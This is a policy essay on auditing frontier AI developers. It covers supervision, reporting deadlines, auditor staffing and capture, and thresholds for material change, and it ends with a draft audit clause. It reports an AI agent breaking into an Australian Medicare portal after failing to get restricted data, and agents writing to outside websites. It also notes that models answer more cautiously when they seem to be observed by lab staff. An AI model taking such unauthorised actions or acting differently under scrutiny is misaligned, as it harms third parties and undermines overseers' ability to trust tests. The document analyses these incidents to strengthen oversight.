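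In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Those teams came to know one institution well, but not everyone on them needed to work on site. British regulators generally supervise banks without posting staff to them permanently. With AI developers too, officials' right to see information and ask questions probably matters more than where they work.

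Wills proposes a law prohibiting companies from training models above a certain size unless they accept supervision. Supervisors could then learn about new abilities before the public did and see how developers used unreleased models internally. In his fuller paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and he argues that frontier AI is such a case.

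*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines supervision with scheduled reviews. A standing government team would examine each developer's safety practices, while other officials tested its models. An incident or a whistleblower's report could prompt an extra examination. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

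ARI illustrates how this might work with a fictional company called Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 examiners joins the company permanently. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and a separate team of government specialists has 30 days to test it. If they find nothing and do not obtain more time, Unicorn may go ahead. In the story, the specialists' tools get further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's own tests did, so Unicorn's published framework requires it to pause internal use until it has strengthened its safeguards.

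A fixed testing period protects the developer from an indefinite wait, but it also limits how many changes officials can test. In the story, a model needs one evaluation before internal use and another before public release. If each took 30 days, a developer that released a model every 110 days would need 60 days of government testing per release. A developer that changed its model every month would need 60 days of testing each month. Officials would have to run several evaluations at once, slow the developer down or leave smaller changes untested.

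The studies of American banks give supervision some support, though the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse still missed the corrosion there.

### An event trigger on trial

Event-triggered audits depend on somebody noticing the event. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get restricted data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

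OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The table gives Australian dates, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past activity | 54 |
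| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI safety institute have heard about it | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from breach to notification because it starts from the American date. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the time it took after the discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

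A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the 83-day delay between the breach and the government learning of it. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known by 15 August, 57 days after the breach. Even an instant report would have saved only 29 days, because OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that period.

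A visiting auditor would probably not have found the breach either. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If ten runs in a billion involved a break-in and an auditor read 100,000 at random, she would have about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing any of them. Software therefore has to do the searching, and the auditor can test it by planting fake records of break-ins and counting how many it flags.

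The government was slow too. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's senior contacts did not help, although Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia's systems had also missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

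Outsiders can sometimes notice what a developer has missed or kept quiet. On 3 August, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had exceeded the limits of a cyber test. The test had begun on 25 July, so the problem was found within nine days at most, though people running a test have good reason to watch it closely. In September, outside researchers described about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, part of an episode in which OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If only the developer could trigger an audit, such discoveries would not lead to one until the company chose to confirm them.

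Australia is planning rules for reporting future AI incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies had been free to decide whether to disclose such incidents, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics adds that the reporting deadline is unsettled and that companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties. Like the low fines for prompt admission in models of self-reporting, this protection encourages companies to report what they know. It gives them no reason to search harder for incidents unless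 the penalty is much larger when others discover one.

### Who would do all this work?

Few people could audit a frontier developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Krywko reports Chiodo's view in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* and notes that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit.

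This is a good argument against repeating full audits every quarter. Suppose a full audit takes ten specialists eight weeks, and each specialist works 45 weeks a year. Five developers would need about 9 specialists for annual audits and 36 for quarterly ones. If each developer instead had one full audit and three short reviews a year, with four people spending three weeks on each review, 13 specialists would be enough. Permanent teams of the size described in ARI's story would require 50 to 60 examiners.

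ARI does not think there is a healthy market of private auditors yet, so it would start with government examiners and bring in private ones only where officials certified that there were enough. This avoids relying on firms that may never appear, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the developer. That would make more experts available but make audits somewhat less independent.

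Audits also take time from the people who keep the models safe. Gomez and colleagues point out that every review brings interviews, document requests and corrections to track. A review after an incident also arrives while staff are still dealing with the incident. Collecting logs automatically would save them some of this work. A rule can also have staff send a short notice at once and meet the auditors a week or two later. A triggered review should cover only what changed, or developers will have a strong reason to avoid triggering one.

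### Keeping secrets and keeping a distance

Auditors and supervisors who can see a developer's most sensitive information may attract spies and thieves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors, and run their tests in a secure environment where the company cannot watch them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use. Surprise checks are harder to secure than planned ones, but a regulator could clear a group of inspectors in advance and choose from them when a check is due.

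Safe access can bring auditors too close to the company. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were commenting in Krywko's article on Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, but public officials would also be tempted to go easy on staff they had befriended.

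ARI would rotate examiners, restrict their moves to and from the companies, and pay private auditors through a fund run by the regulator. In its fictional account, the resident examiners are also separate from the specialists who test models at every company. This separation seems especially useful because the specialists can compare developers and have less time to make friends at any one of them. The drawback of rotation is that each new examiner has to learn how the company works.

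Surprise has another weakness in AI audits. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that models' answers varied somewhat with who the user appeared to be, and tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. The average effect was small, but it means that a model can respond differently to a test even when the test surprises the staff. Auditors can partly avoid this by studying records of ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of such records do not help to anticipate new problems, so auditors would still need deliberate tests.

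### What counts as a material change?

Any audit triggered by changes to a model needs a threshold for how large a change must be. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this. Incidents also lack an agreed definition. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, or unintended behaviour by AI, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

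If the developer decides which changes are material, it controls when a review happens. A narrow numerical test can miss a series of small changes. Suppose a rule requires a review when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 20 per cent. A developer could make four updates that each raise the score by 5 per cent, leaving it about 22 per cent higher than at the start without a review. The rule should therefore compare each new version with the last one that auditors examined, rather than with the previous version.

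Regulators can also use several simple measures together. For changes in automated research, ARI proposes figures auditors can check, such as the share of computing power used without human direction and the share of AI output that a person reviews. In ARI's story, the first figure jumps by more than 40 per cent in one area of work while human review falls, and Unicorn reports the change. Such measures will miss some dangerous changes and flag some harmless ones. Regulators can adjust them after seeing the first results, which they could not do if they waited for a perfect definition.

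### A model clause

The following draft clause does not appear in any law, bill or published proposal, and its numbers are starting points for a regulator to test. "Auditor" means an independent body that the regulator has approved.

1. The auditor must finish a full audit of the developer within 12 months of finishing the last one, and an audit of its safeguards, security and monitoring within 6 months of the last. Each audit must cover the whole period since the previous one.
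2. Every month, the regulator must draw lots that give each developer a one in six chance of an extra check, however recently it had one. Inspectors must arrive within two working days of giving notice. The regulator must publish the number of extra checks it makes each year.
3. The developer must notify the regulator and the auditor at least 30 days before it starts to use a model, internally or publicly, that needed 25 per cent more computing power to train than the last version audited, or that reaches a danger threshold in the developer's framework. The same applies before it gives a model a new kind of access to outside systems or weakens a safeguard on which the last audit relied.
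4. The developer must search its records at least every 14 days for unauthorised access by its models to other people's systems, and for unauthorised access by anyone to its model weights. It must report any case to the regulator's duty officer within 72 hours of finding it. The regulator may also act on a report from anyone else.
5. After a notice or report, the auditor must review whatever has changed or gone wrong within 30 days. The developer's certificate does not cover a change until the auditor has approved it.
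6. The developer may ask for an earlier audit. Only the regulator may postpone one, once and for no more than 30 days, by giving written reasons before the due date. If the regulator does not reply, the original date stands. While an audit is overdue, the developer may not start to use a new model.

The maximum interval in part 1 protects against problems that would not trigger an audit, such as a slow decline in how managers treat safety warnings. It is measured from one completed audit to the next because calendar-year rules allow long gaps. Each audit covers the whole period since the last one, so a developer gains less by preparing only in the final few weeks.

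Random checks give the developer a reason to take care even on the day after an audit. If the chance of a check is one in six each month, a developer gets two a year on average and has about an 11 per cent chance of getting none. The published total of checks shows developers that the regulator carries them out.

The notice in part 3 allows time for a review before the change takes effect, when the review can still prevent harm. The thresholds measure change from the last audited version, so small updates cannot add up unnoticed. They also apply to internal use, because the model that entered the Medicare portal was not public.

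Part 4 addresses the 54 days that passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. If the company had searched its records every 14 days and each search had worked, it would have found the breach by 3 July and reported it by 6 July, 17 days after it happened instead of 83. Its August review found the evidence, so a search could work, though a routine one might have missed it. The auditor can plant records to test whether routine searches find them. The duty officer is there so that the report does not wait in a public inbox.

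The review in part 5 has a deadline because a developer should not have to wait indefinitely for an auditor. If the certificate excludes unreviewed changes, customers also know which version they can rely on.

Part 6 lets a developer have more scrutiny than the rule requires, but not less. To prevent a delay like the one at Davis-Besse, the developer must make its case before the due date, and silence leaves the date unchanged. The penalty for a late audit stops new models but not existing services, because a regulator would hesitate to cut off millions of users over a missed date.
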